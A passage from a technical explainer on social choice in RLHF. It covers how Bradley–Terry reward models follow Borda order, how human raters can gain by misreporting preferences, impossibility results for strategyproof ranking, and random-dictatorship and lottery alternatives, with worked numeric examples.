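Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry scores put the responses in the same order. It assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response, and comparisons in which both responses come at random from the same pool of candidates. Where the average loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which works out as

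average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y).

The left side is y's expected win rate under the fitted model, and the right side is its actual win rate. The best fit matches every response's overall win rate, though it may get individual pairs wrong. Since σ is increasing and every response faces the same pool of opponents, a response with a higher score has a higher expected win rate. Expected and actual win rates agree, so it also has a higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, a response with a higher Borda score has a higher score under the model.

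The condition on win rates is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They also cover the case, omitted from the short proof, in which all raters prefer one response to every other. The loss then keeps falling as that response's score rises, so no finite score minimizes the loss. A small penalty on large scores solves this problem and preserves the Borda order.

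Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is also its average percentile, meaning the share of candidates that a rater values less, averaged over all raters. Only a response's position counts, so it makes no difference whether Rater 1, who puts B in the middle, values it at 0.9 or at 0.1. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

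Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Half of the simulated raters valued the options above 0.8 more than all the others, and the other half considered them worthless. These options had the highest average utility, but the fitted scores closely matched the Borda scores, which ranked them below many options on which the raters agreed. Whether this is a fault depends on the case. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that promotes compromises over polarising responses, and report the classic complaint that it also promotes bland responses.

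The Borda result also depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the pool also contains C′, a paraphrase of C that all three raters in the running example rank just below C. Rater 1's ranking is then A, B, C, C′, and the Borda totals are 4 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 3 for C′. A, B and C were tied without the paraphrase, but C now wins, even though no rater has changed how they rank those three. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings.

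### Gaining from one false answer

In the running example, Rater 1's false report BAC moves a single point from A to B:

| Borda points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters honest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater 1 reports BAC | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the developer selects the response with the highest score and breaks ties with equal probability, Rater 1's false answer raises their expected utility from 0.63 to 0.9. The gain is smaller if the policy only tilts towards high scores. In the previous section, the same false answer at a tilt strength of 1 raised Rater 1's expected utility from 0.633 to 0.640, and a stronger tilt increases this gain.

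Rater 1 gives up on their favourite to secure a good second choice. A rater can also do the opposite and bury their favourite's strongest rival. Suppose two raters report ABC and three report BAC. B wins with 8 points against 7 for A and none for C. If one of the raters who prefer A instead reports ACB, putting B below the response everybody considers worst, B drops to 7 points and ties with A. That rater helped A by lying only about B and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport in RLHF. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found the same weakness in public leaderboards that rank language models with the Bradley–Terry model (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

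### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this and treat the size of the majority as noise. The derivation above still applies, except that P(y ≻ z) is 1 if a majority prefers y and 0 if a majority prefers z. A response's win rate becomes the share of other candidates it beats in a majority vote, so the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and call the method Copeland RLHF.

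Their main argument for it is that a Condorcet winner always comes first, since it wins every contest. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this. If three raters report ABC and two report BCA, a majority prefers A to both B and C, but B gets 7 points and A only 6.

Rater 1 still has a reason to lie under majority labels, however. With three responses and no tied contests, choosing the response with the most wins and breaking ties by an equal draw is the same as choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and drawing equally among all three if there isn't. The first section showed that Rater 1 gains about 0.27 by lying under this rule.

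The false answer also changes the scores more with majority labels than with the original ones. In the ordinary fit, B's lead over A after the lie was only 0.94, because a third of the labels still favoured A over B. Majority labels leave out this dissent, so in the data B always beats A and C, and C always beats A. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gaps between the scores widen, and only a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops the gaps from growing. By reversing one 2–1 majority, Rater 1 can push the policy almost entirely to B, even at a modest tilt strength. However, a false label changes nothing when the majority is large, as it is in most comparisons, whereas it always shifts the Borda scores a little.

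Xiao and colleagues also use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well. A second label for every comparison would double the cost, so they assume that exactly one rater labels each pair. Every recorded result is then unanimous and the standard fit is the same as the Copeland fit, so the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, if the data contain one. But only one rater decided each of that response's wins. Suppose two thirds of all raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer A to C. If a randomly drawn rater answers each comparison, A wins both with a probability of only 4/9. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets.

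### A random rater for each comparison

Sending each comparison to a randomly drawn rater doesn't remove the reason to misreport, because the expected loss and the Borda order are the same as if every rater had answered every comparison.

In the running example, Rater 1 receives about a third of the comparisons between A and B. By choosing B every time, they reduce A's share of these labels from two thirds to one third, the same drop as when all three raters label every comparison. With many labels, the Borda scores are again in the ratio 2 : 4 : 3, so B comes first.

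With very few labels, the draw matters more. Suppose the developer collects only one label for each of the three pairs, each from a rater drawn separately, and selects the response with the most wins, with an equal draw if all three have one. If Rater 1 answers B whenever they have to choose between A and B, the chances change as follows:

| Chance of selection | A | B | C | Rater 1's expected utility |
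|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters honest | 9/27 | 9/27 | 9/27 | 0.633 |
| Rater 1 prefers B to A in every answer | 5/27 | 14/27 | 8/27 | 0.652 |

The gain from lying shrinks from 0.27 to about 0.02, mostly because Rater 1 often doesn't get to answer the question. Lying now helps only raters who value B above 0.8, instead of above 0.5. It still helps some raters because a false answer about A and B, combined with other people's answers about C, lowers C's chance of selection.

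Pooled labels are safe from manipulation in one special setting. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that only choose between two given options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They assume a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If raters always pick the option they prefer, and each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question, standard training has the same average effect as letting a randomly drawn rater decide, so no rater can gain from lying.

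The condition on win rates explains why. Suppose a system trained on the running example receives two of the three responses at random and chooses y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Its chance of choosing a given response is then proportional to that response's Borda points. Rater 1's lie changes the chances from one third each to 2/9 for A and 4/9 for B, while C stays at one third, so Rater 1's expected utility falls from 0.633 to 0.622. A language model writing an answer doesn't choose between two given responses, so the same lie also lowers C's probability, as in the previous section.

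### Other ways to produce a ranking

The Borda and Copeland orders are only two of the many rankings a developer could use. To find out whether another ranking rule is strategyproof, we first have to decide what raters want from a ranking. If Rater 1's true ranking is ABC, it isn't obvious whether they should prefer BAC or CAB as the collective result.

Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measures this by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. BAC orders one pair differently from ABC, and CAB orders two differently, so Rater 1 prefers BAC. A ranking rule is strategyproof in this sense if no rater can bring the collective ranking closer to their own by misreporting. Researchers often use the same distance to combine rankings, as in the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to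 the reported ones.

Stergios Athanasoglou and others had already shown that the Kemeny rule is strategyproof with up to three options if the developer breaks ties suitably. The rule is also anonymous, and it is unanimous in the sense that the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every rater does. These properties are therefore easier to achieve together when ranking three responses than when selecting one of them, at least if raters judge rankings by Kemeny distance.

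With four options, the Kemeny rule fails. Lederer gives an example with five raters:

| Rater | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Rater 1 | ABCD |
| Rater 2 | CDAB |
| Rater 3 | DBAC |
| Rater 4 | BCDA |
| Rater 5 | ADCB |

The Kemeny rule returns DABC, which disagrees with the five reports on 13 pairs in total, while CDAB disagrees with them on 14. If Rater 4 swaps their top two and reports CBDA, the totals become 14 for DABC and 13 for CDAB, so the rule returns CDAB. This reduces the distance to Rater 4's true ranking from 4 to 3. However, the new ranking puts C above B, while Rater 4 and the honest result both put B above C. Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proved that under the Kemeny rule, any lie that brings some pairs into line with the rater's true ranking also reverses at least one pair on which the honest result agreed with it.

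Lederer's main theorem extends the failure to almost every rule a developer might consider. No ranking rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof if there are

- at least five options and an even number of raters, or
- four options and a number of raters divisible by 4.

The Borda count is anonymous and unanimous, so the theorem applies to it. A second theorem covers majority-consistent rules, which must return the majority's order whenever the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles. The Copeland rule is majority-consistent because in such a ranking the first option wins every contest, the second wins all but one, and so on. No majority-consistent rule is strategyproof with four options and three or more raters. With more than four options, the proof covers nine or more raters, except 10, 12, 14 and 16.

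The main theorem leaves out odd numbers of raters, partly because the impossibility fails in some of those cases. A computer search found rules that satisfy all three conditions with four options and three or five raters. But a developer can't count on an odd-sized panel to avoid the impossibility. With five or more options and an odd number of raters, three or more, no anonymous and strategyproof rule satisfies a slightly stronger form of unanimity, which requires x to rank above y whenever all raters but one prefer x to y. If such a rule existed, fixing one rater's report would produce a rule for an even number of raters that contradicts the main theorem. Lederer notes that all common rules satisfy the stronger condition when there are enough raters for the number of options.

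### A proof by computer

With two raters and five options, there are 120 possible rankings and 120² = 14,400 pairs of reports. Lederer wrote the three conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables, each standing for a statement such as "these two reports lead to that ranking". A SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, found in under a minute that none satisfies this one. The same method settled the case of four raters and four options.

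Two arguments extend these results to larger numbers of options and raters. A suitable rule for six options would give one for five, because the developer could add a sixth option at the bottom of every report, apply the rule and delete that option from the result. A rule for four raters would give one for two, because the developer could count each report twice. If one of the two raters could gain from lying under the new rule, then one of that rater's two copies could gain from lying under the old one. This is why the theorem holds for all multiples of two raters in one case and all multiples of four in the other.

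The shortest readable proof for two raters is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so checking it by hand would be impractical. Eberl and Lederer (2026) published a version for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against basic rules of logic. This version verifies both impossibility theorems under the exact conditions given above.

### How much a false ranking can gain

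A rule that raters can manipulate may still be acceptable if they gain little. To measure the gain, Lederer defines a rater's utility as the number of pairs on which the collective ranking agrees with their own. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply this utility, over all possible reports and numbers of raters. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof.

| Rule | Incentive ratio with m options (m ≥ 4) | With nine options |
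|---|---|---|
| Borda count and other positional scoring rules | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Kemeny rule | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | Between 27 and 36 |
| Kemeny rule with squared distances | m(m − 1)/2 | 36 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 7 |

Positional scoring rules, such as the Borda count, give points for each place in a ranking. Their ratio is unbounded because a rater who agrees with the honest result on no pairs can still gain by misreporting. This happens in the running example if the developer breaks ties in the order C, B, A. Honest reports lead to the ranking CBA, the exact reverse of Rater 1's. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, the result becomes BCA, which puts B above C, as Rater 1 prefers. The gain is only one pair, but the ratio counts as infinite because it divides one by zero. Under the Borda count, the gain can also be large. Lederer describes reports from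 which a rater can go from agreeing on no pairs to agreeing on about m²/4, roughly half of all pairs.

Under the Kemeny rule, a rater who disagrees with every pairwise comparison in the ranking that honest reporting produces can't gain by lying. But a rater who agrees with just one of those comparisons can sometimes lie to get a result that matches almost their entire ranking.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders options by the worst place that any rater gives them. An option that nobody ranks below third comes ahead of one that somebody ranks fourth. The rule's ratio of m − 2 is the lowest possible for a unanimous rule that scores each option by how often it appears in each place. Lederer also shows that the bound improves when a few raters rank many options. That case is closer to RLHF, where a prompt may have up to nine responses and very few raters.

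The rule limits manipulation largely by giving raters less to influence. In the running example, each response is somebody's last choice, so all three tie, and Rater 1's false report changes nothing. The order then depends entirely on how the developer breaks ties. A single careless or hostile rater can send any response to the bottom by ranking it last. With many raters, almost every response will be somebody's last choice, and a good response that one person ranks last will place no higher than a bad one that everybody ranks last.

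### When raters care about the policy

Raters in RLHF care about the policy, and Xiao and colleagues consider the policy's distribution over responses more important than a ranking or a winner. The Kemeny distance only roughly reflects what raters care about.

With three responses, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof by Lederer's definition, but Rater 1 can still gain by misreporting. Honest reports leave ABC, BCA and CAB tied, each with a total distance of 4. If the developer breaks the tie in favour of CAB, Rater 1 can change the result to BCA by reporting BAC. Both results disagree with Rater 1's true ranking on two pairs, so the lie brings no improvement in Kemeny distance. But if the policy mostly produces the top response, Rater 1 now mostly gets B, worth 0.9 to them, instead of C, worth 0.

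The distance can also exaggerate what a rater gains. It counts a swap between the two worst responses as much as a swap between the two best, even if the policy almost never produces the worst two. It also ignores how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. For Rater 1, the order of B and C matters nine times as much as the order of A and B, since the first pair differs in value by 0.9 and the second by 0.1.

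Lederer considers a more general measure that gives a separate weight to each place in the collective ranking. Each option contributes the number of options below it that the rater also considers worse, multiplied by the weight of its place, and the measure is the sum of these contributions. Equal weights give the ordinary Kemeny utility, and the main theorem applies. If only the first place has any weight, raters care only about the winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A policy with a strong tilt is close to this case. Lederer leaves open whether an attractive strategyproof rule exists for any weights in between.

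Even a strategyproof ranking would not determine what the policy does. A ranking only orders the responses, but training needs scores, and the policy's probabilities of giving each response depend on the gaps between those scores. The developer would have to choose the gaps. If they depend on the raters' reports, a rater might gain by widening or narrowing them without changing the order. The Kemeny rule would also require several raters to rank all of the same responses, and with nine responses there are 362,880 possible collective rankings to consider.

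Lederer points out that a developer can avoid the impossibility by drawing one rater at random and returning that rater's ranking unchanged. This rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof for any number of options and raters. A rater's false report matters only if that rater is drawn, and then it replaces their true ranking with another. The argument doesn't require the Kemeny distance, only that each rater considers their own ranking the best possible result.

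## Drawing one rater at random

A developer can turn random dictatorship into a training method by fitting a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons. At the start of each conversation, the developer draws one rater, with equal probability, and the assistant answers according to that rater's reward function alone. If the developer drew again for every message, the assistant might contradict itself within a conversation. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention one way to build this, which is to give each person an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a shared language model.

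### Why a false report doesn't pay

A rater cannot gain by reporting falsely, because an honest report already produces the response they like best if the developer draws them, and their report has no effect if the developer draws someone else.

In the running example, honest reports give A, B and C a one-third chance each, and Rater 1's expected utility is 0.633. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, the developer answers with B after drawing Rater 1 or Rater 2 and with C after drawing Rater 3, which lowers Rater 1's expected utility to 0.6. Under standard training, the same lie raised it to 0.640.

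An earlier section showed that with three or more options, no other anonymous rule is both strategyproof and ex post efficient. A developer who doesn't insist on anonymity can give some raters a better chance of being drawn, for instance those who know the subject. But the chances must not depend on the reports, because favouring raters who agree with the majority, for example, would again give raters a reason to lie.

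The penalty for lying is small in a large pool. Among 1,000 raters, Rater 1 loses 0.0001 by reporting falsely. Raters can never gain by lying under this rule, but they have almost no reason to answer carefully.

### From a reward function to an answer

Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy with those properties. The usual way of training a policy causes this problem here. Suppose the developer draws Rater 1, the base model gives all three responses equal probability, and the tilt strength is 1. If Rater 1 truthfully reports rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the policy produces C about 16% of the time, and Rater 1's expected utility is 0.80. If Rater 1 exaggerates by reporting 10, 9 and 0, the policy almost never produces C, and the expected utility rises to 0.97.

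The guarantee returns if the policy is the best one for the drawn rater within a fixed set. For example, the base model can write several candidate responses and the developer can pick the one that the drawn rater's reward function scores highest, so that only the order of the scores matters. Or the developer can choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those within a fixed distance of the base model, instead of subtracting a penalty for distance. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that, for raters whose utility is a weighted sum of features, a procedure is strategyproof if and only if it gives each rater their favourite item from a menu that their own report cannot change.

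The drawn answer must also be final. Suppose a chatbot makes two separate draws and shows both answers to a user, who keeps the one they prefer. The user shares the tastes of one of the three raters, picked at random. With honest reports, each response still has a one-third chance of being kept. If Rater 1 reports BAC, B's chance rises to 20/27 and C's falls to 7/27, so Rater 1's expected utility rises from 0.633 to 0.667. Rater 1 gains because two out of three users prefer B to C, while only one in three prefers A to C. A button that lets users regenerate an answer can have the same effect.

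Serving a separate model for every rater may be unnecessary. For systems that choose between two given options, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can give every rater the same expected welfare as the lottery. A rater's welfare depends on the model only through what they call its impact, which is the average difference in features between the two options, weighted by the model's probability of picking the first option minus one half. Some model can achieve the average of the raters' ideal impacts, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, and its own randomness replaces the draw. For open-ended text, a developer could train one policy on answers from the drawn raters' models, but the guarantee would hold only to the extent that the policy gives each answer as often as the lottery would.

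### Drawing a whole ranking

If a safety filter may reject the drawn rater's first choice, the developer can use the rater's whole ranking and take the highest-ranked response that passes. Raters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as the filter's decisions don't depend on the reports.

Drawing one rater's whole ranking at random is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, so it avoids Lederer's impossibility theorem. It has all three properties only because it uses chance. Lederer cites a result by Athanasoglou and colleagues that no anonymous rule without chance is strategyproof if it always returns one of the reported rankings, as the draw does.

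Under the Kemeny rule, Rater 4 of the previous section's five raters could lower the distance between the collective ranking and their own from 4 to 3 by reporting CBDA instead of BCDA. If the developer draws one of the five rankings at random, the distances from Rater 4's true ranking are 3, 3, 3, 0 and 6, an average of 3. The false report changes the 0 to a 1 and raises the average to 3.2.

Raters may also consider some responses equally good. The usual extension, random serial dictatorship, draws an order of all the raters. The first keeps their favourites, the second keeps the best of what remains, and so on, with an equal draw if several responses survive. This is strategyproof but can waste probability, as an example from Brandl and colleagues shows:

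| Rater | Preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A and C equally, then B, then D |
| Rater 2 | B and D equally, then A, then C |
| Rater 3 | A, D, B, C |
| Rater 4 | B, C, A, D |

The rule gives A and B a 5/12 chance each and C and D a 1/12 chance each. All four raters would rather toss a coin between A and B.

### Losing a shared second choice

Suppose k raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and all have the same second choice S, worth 0.9. Everything else is worth nothing to them. Random dictatorship never selects S. Each rater gets their favourite with probability 1/k, so their expected utility is 1/k, whereas S would give everyone 0.9. With 10 raters the rule achieves a ninth of the best possible welfare, and with 100 raters a ninetieth. As the value of S approaches 1, this fraction approaches 1/k.

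If no utility is negative, the rule's expected total utility is at least 1/k of the best possible, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, and that chance alone is worth at least 1/k of what any other response would give them. A later section discusses Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that strategyproof methods in general can suffer the same k-fold loss.

Part of the problem is that rankings don't show how much the raters value S. With 10 raters, selecting S is better than the draw only if S is worth more than 0.1 to them on average. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, summarises what is known when each rater's utilities add up to 1. Even the best lottery rule can then fall short of the highest possible total utility by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of options. For the best rule without a lottery,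 the factor can grow with the square of the number of options.

The draw also ignores how strongly a minority feels. Suppose nine raters prefer X to Y by 1 each, and a tenth prefers Y to X by 10. Y is better by 1 in total, but the draw selects X nine times out of ten, so a coin toss would do better. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss and prove that the share of the best possible welfare a random dictatorship achieves can then be arbitrarily small.

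They found much smaller losses in data on real choices. They fitted a utility function to each person's past choices in four domains and calculated how far the draw fell short of the highest total welfare:

| Domain | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions of a person's other choices | Average majority lead (percentage points) | Welfare lost by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 480 | 87.8% | 66 | 15.7% |
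| Language-model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 60 | 26.0% |
| Who should get donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 41 | 41.8% |

The draw has a smaller downside where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed more about how much a feature matters than about whether it counts for or against an option. When the models followed people's preferences closely, the draw also spread welfare more evenly between people than standard training did.

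These losses would probably be larger for a chatbot. Every choice in the data was between two given options, so no question had a third response that everyone could accept. A language model can write such a response, and random dictatorship will not select it unless it is somebody's favourite.

### When preferences reflect distances

The result is more favourable if we can place raters and responses in a common space where each rater prefers closer responses. One dimension of this space might be a response's length or political leaning. The distortion of a rule that uses only rankings is the worst-case ratio between the expected average distance from the raters to the response it selects and the smallest average distance for any response.

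Random dictatorship has a distortion of 3, however many raters and responses there are. Let x be the response with the lowest cost, and let t be the favourite of the drawn rater i. Since i is at least as close to t as to x, the distance d from any other rater j to t satisfies

d(j, t) ≤ d(j, x) + d(x, i) + d(i, t) ≤ d(j, x) + 2·d(i, x).

Averaging over both raters gives at most three times the cost of x.

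With distances, passing over the shared second choice S does limited damage. Suppose every rater is at distance 1 from S and just under 1 from their favourite, which lies on the side away from S. Other raters' favourites are then about 3 away, because the path to them leads through S. With many raters, the response drawn is therefore about three times as far from the raters on average as S is. Without distances, one rater's favourite could be arbitrarily worse than S for the others.

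The best rule without chance has a distortion of 3. In Shah's example, Rater 1 prefers A and Rater 2 prefers B. If Rater 1 is at A and Rater 2 is halfway between A and B, then B's total distance from the raters is three times A's. The same rankings also fit the reverse case, with Rater 2 at B and Rater 1 halfway, where A's total distance is three times B's. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of only twice the minimum in either case, so lotteries can do better in principle, though no lottery rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126.

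*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) comes close to this limit with a rule that achieves a distortion of 5/2. Another researcher, Frank, found the same rule independently. With probability one half, the rule uses a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in an expected majority comparison. Otherwise it uses a "veto lottery", in which each response starts with a score equal to its share of first places, and every rater steadily lowers the score of the response they like least among those still above zero. The veto lottery then picks each response with probability proportional to its average score over the process.

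Shah lowered the bound to 2.1441 with a different lottery. The number of responses drawn from it, D, is random and can be 1, 2, 9 or 10. If a random rater picks their favorite of the D responses, no fixed response beats that favorite with probability greater than the expected value of 1/(D + 1).

Neither rule is strategyproof. In the running example, Ye's rule selects A, B and C with probability 1/3 each when the raters report honestly. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, B becomes the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always selects it. The veto lottery selects B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. Overall, Ye's rule then selects B with probability 11/12, and Rater 1's expected utility rises from 0.633 to 0.825.

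No adjustment could lower the distortion and keep the rule strategyproof. If every rater is located at their common favourite, that response has a total distance of zero from the raters and any other has a positive one, so a rule with finite distortion must select the common favourite with certainty. By the theorem from the earlier section, a strategyproof rule that always selects a unanimous favourite among three or more options is a random dictatorship. Giving raters unequal chances of being drawn doesn't help either, because all the favourites in the example with S have the same total distance from the raters. In a large pool, strategyproofness therefore raises the best possible distortion from at most 2.1441 to 3.

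That is a moderate loss if distances describe the raters' preferences well. Distances describe them poorly if a response is harmless to most raters and disastrous for one, or if raters in otherwise similar positions value a response very differently.

### Extreme favourites

*Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (Jia and Peng, 2026) points out that a lottery can do well in expectation and still sometimes select a very bad response. Suppose 999 raters are right at response X, and one rater is far away at response Y. The raters' total distance from Y is 999 times their total distance from X. Random dictatorship selects Y only once in 1,000 draws on average, so its expected total distance is only about twice that of X. But a service that used it for a million conversations a day would give answers like Y about a thousand times a day.

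Jia and Peng study rules that produce a short list of options, possibly with repeats, and draw one entry at random, with each entry equally likely. A list of 164 entries is enough to bring the distortion below 3, and the distortion approaches 5/2 as the list gets longer. They start from Ye and Frank's rule and remove options that the veto process eliminates early. A developer could read all 164 responses before releasing any of them. But because the distortion is below 3, raters can manipulate the list.

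Under random dictatorship, a developer can exclude harmful responses with a fixed filter and leave the guarantee intact, because the drawn rater still gets their favourite among the rest. Excluding raters for unusual reports is different. Suppose nine raters report CBA, and Rater 1's true ranking is ABC, the exact reverse. If the developer drops Rater 1 for disagreeing too much, C wins for certain and Rater 1 gets nothing. By reporting BCA, which differs from the others on only one pair, Rater 1 may stay in the pool and get a one-in-ten chance of B, worth 0.09. (Someone with several accounts also gets several tickets in the draw, a problem for a later section.)

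### Few comparisons per rater

The draw requires a reward function for each rater, but most raters supply too few comparisons to train one from scratch. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a function for each person from about 57 comparisons of language-model responses by describing each response with only 15 features. For trolley problems, described with 20 features, the fitted functions predicted a person's other choices only a little better than guessing.

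More data would not remove all the errors. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Honest comparisons may also not lead to the best function the system could give a rater if the available features leave out something the rater cares about. A rater who understands the system might then do better by slanting their answers to make up for the missing feature. The proof above assumes an honest report leads to the rater's favourite response, so it does not rule this out.

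Pooling raters' data is the obvious remedy, for example by pulling each person's function towards the average or by learning the features from everybody's comparisons, but it lets a rater's answers affect other raters' functions, so lying may benefit the rater even if the developer draws someone else. A language model that turns responses into numbers and stays fixed during training, like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues used, doesn't by itself create this problem, since no rater's answers change it.

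Fitting one function per group also gives each function more data. But a group's function is an aggregate, and a member can manipulate it if the developer pools the group's comparisons in the standard way. If the developer uses raters' reports to form the groups, a rater may also lie to get into a different group.

### Ensembles fitted to pooled answers

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid the shortage of data by ignoring who gave which answer. They fit an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. To answer a prompt, the developer can draw one function with probability equal to its weight and use the policy trained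 on it, which looks much like drawing a rater.

The developer builds the ensemble one function at a time, training the first on the raters' vote shares and each later one on the gap between those shares and the ensemble's current predictions. After each step, the developer recalculates all the weights. Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight functions on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. With two to four functions, the ensembles matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that always picks a winner could. The improvement levelled off at around six functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the number of functions needed for a given average accuracy does not depend on the number of raters.

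But vote shares on pairs don't show the raters' favourites. If half the raters report ABC and half report CBA, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half report BAC and half report CAB. Drawing a rater would select A or C in the first population and B or C in the second, yet the ensemble learns from identical data in both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot learn from pairwise data how often raters would rank a response first, and would have to ask them for rankings or for the best of several responses.

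Fitting the functions jointly also loses strategyproofness. Suppose the developer looks for the smallest ensemble that matches the vote shares exactly:

| | All raters honest | Rater 1 reports BAC |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share preferring B to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share preferring C to A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Smallest matching ensemble | ABC, BCA and CAB, with weight 1/3 each | BCA with weight 2/3 and ACB with weight 1/3 |
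| Rater 1's expected utility | 0.633 | 0.933 |

After the lie, the ensemble contains ACB, a ranking that nobody reported, and no function that puts C first. The three reported rankings would match the shares just as well, and drawing one of them would give Rater 1 only 0.6. But the developer cannot use the pooled data to tell the two ensembles apart, and a developer who prefers small ensembles would choose the one that rewards the lie. The stepwise method may not find the smallest ensemble, but it cannot favour the raters' actual rankings either.

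Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outlying functions, those that disagree with the raters far more often than the best single function does. Their limit on the total weight of these functions is loose when raters are divided. If the best function disagrees with raters a quarter of the time, the theorem allows functions that disagree more than three quarters of the time to have up to half the weight, even when the ensemble matches the vote shares perfectly. If outlying functions are removed, which functions remain depends on everyone's reports, and this gives raters another way to influence the draw.

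## Drawing one rater and two responses at random

A developer who has only pooled answers to pairwise questions cannot run a random dictatorship, because those answers don't show each rater's favourite response. Another strategyproof lottery needs only such answers. The developer draws two of the m responses and one rater at random, then returns whichever of the two responses that rater prefers.

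Each pair comes up with probability 2/(m(m − 1)), and y then beats z with probability P(y ≻ z), the share of raters who prefer y. The chance of returning y is therefore

2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ P(y ≻ z), summed over all other responses z.

The sum is y's Borda score, so the rule selects each response with probability proportional to its score. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) calls this "probabilistic Borda" and credits it to a 2003 paper by Heckelman. Standard reward models rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, but here the scores directly set the probabilities.

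In the running example, Rater 1's false report has this effect:

| Pair drawn | All raters honest | Rater 1 reports BAC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 1/3, B 2/3 |
| B and C | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| C and A | C 2/3, A 1/3 | C 2/3, A 1/3 |
| Overall | A 3/9, B 3/9, C 3/9 | A 2/9, B 4/9, C 3/9 |
| Rater 1's expected utility | 0.633 | 0.622 |

The lie matters only if the developer draws Rater 1 and the pair A and B, which happens one time in nine. Rater 1 then gets B instead of A and loses 0.1. As in Gibbard's example of drawing two options from a hat, nobody's answers affect which pair the developer draws, so a false answer cannot help.

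### Barberà's two families

Gibbard's mixture theorem allows many strategyproof rules. Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, identified which of them treat all raters alike and all options alike. As Brandt and colleagues state the result, every such rule is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule.

A point-voting rule draws a rater and then a place in that rater's ranking. Each place's chance of being drawn is fixed in advance and can't be higher than that of the place above it. Random dictatorship always draws first place.

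A supporting-size rule draws a pair from the m options at random and counts how many of the n raters prefer each. An option with k supporters gets probability b_k from that pair, where b_k never falls as k rises and b_k + b_(n−k) = 2/(m(m − 1)). The rule may make b_k proportional to k, or it may give all of the pair's probability to the majority's choice. The second version is called the randomized Copeland rule, and it selects each option with probability proportional to the number of majority contests it wins.

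With three responses, the random-pair rule gives the drawn rater's first choice a probability of 2/3 and the second choice 1/3, which makes it a point-voting rule. It is also the supporting-size rule in which b_k is proportional to k, so the developer can run it on pairwise answers without knowing who gave which answer.

Rater 1 loses more by lying under the randomized Copeland rule. The lie reverses the majority between A and B, which changes the probabilities to 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, and lowers Rater 1's expected utility to 0.6. But for each pair drawn, the developer needs every rater's answer, or at least a reliable estimate of the majority, whereas the random-pair rule needs only one answer. Brandt and colleagues note that several later authors rediscovered both rules, apparently unaware of Barberà's work.

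### Drawing the candidates from the base model

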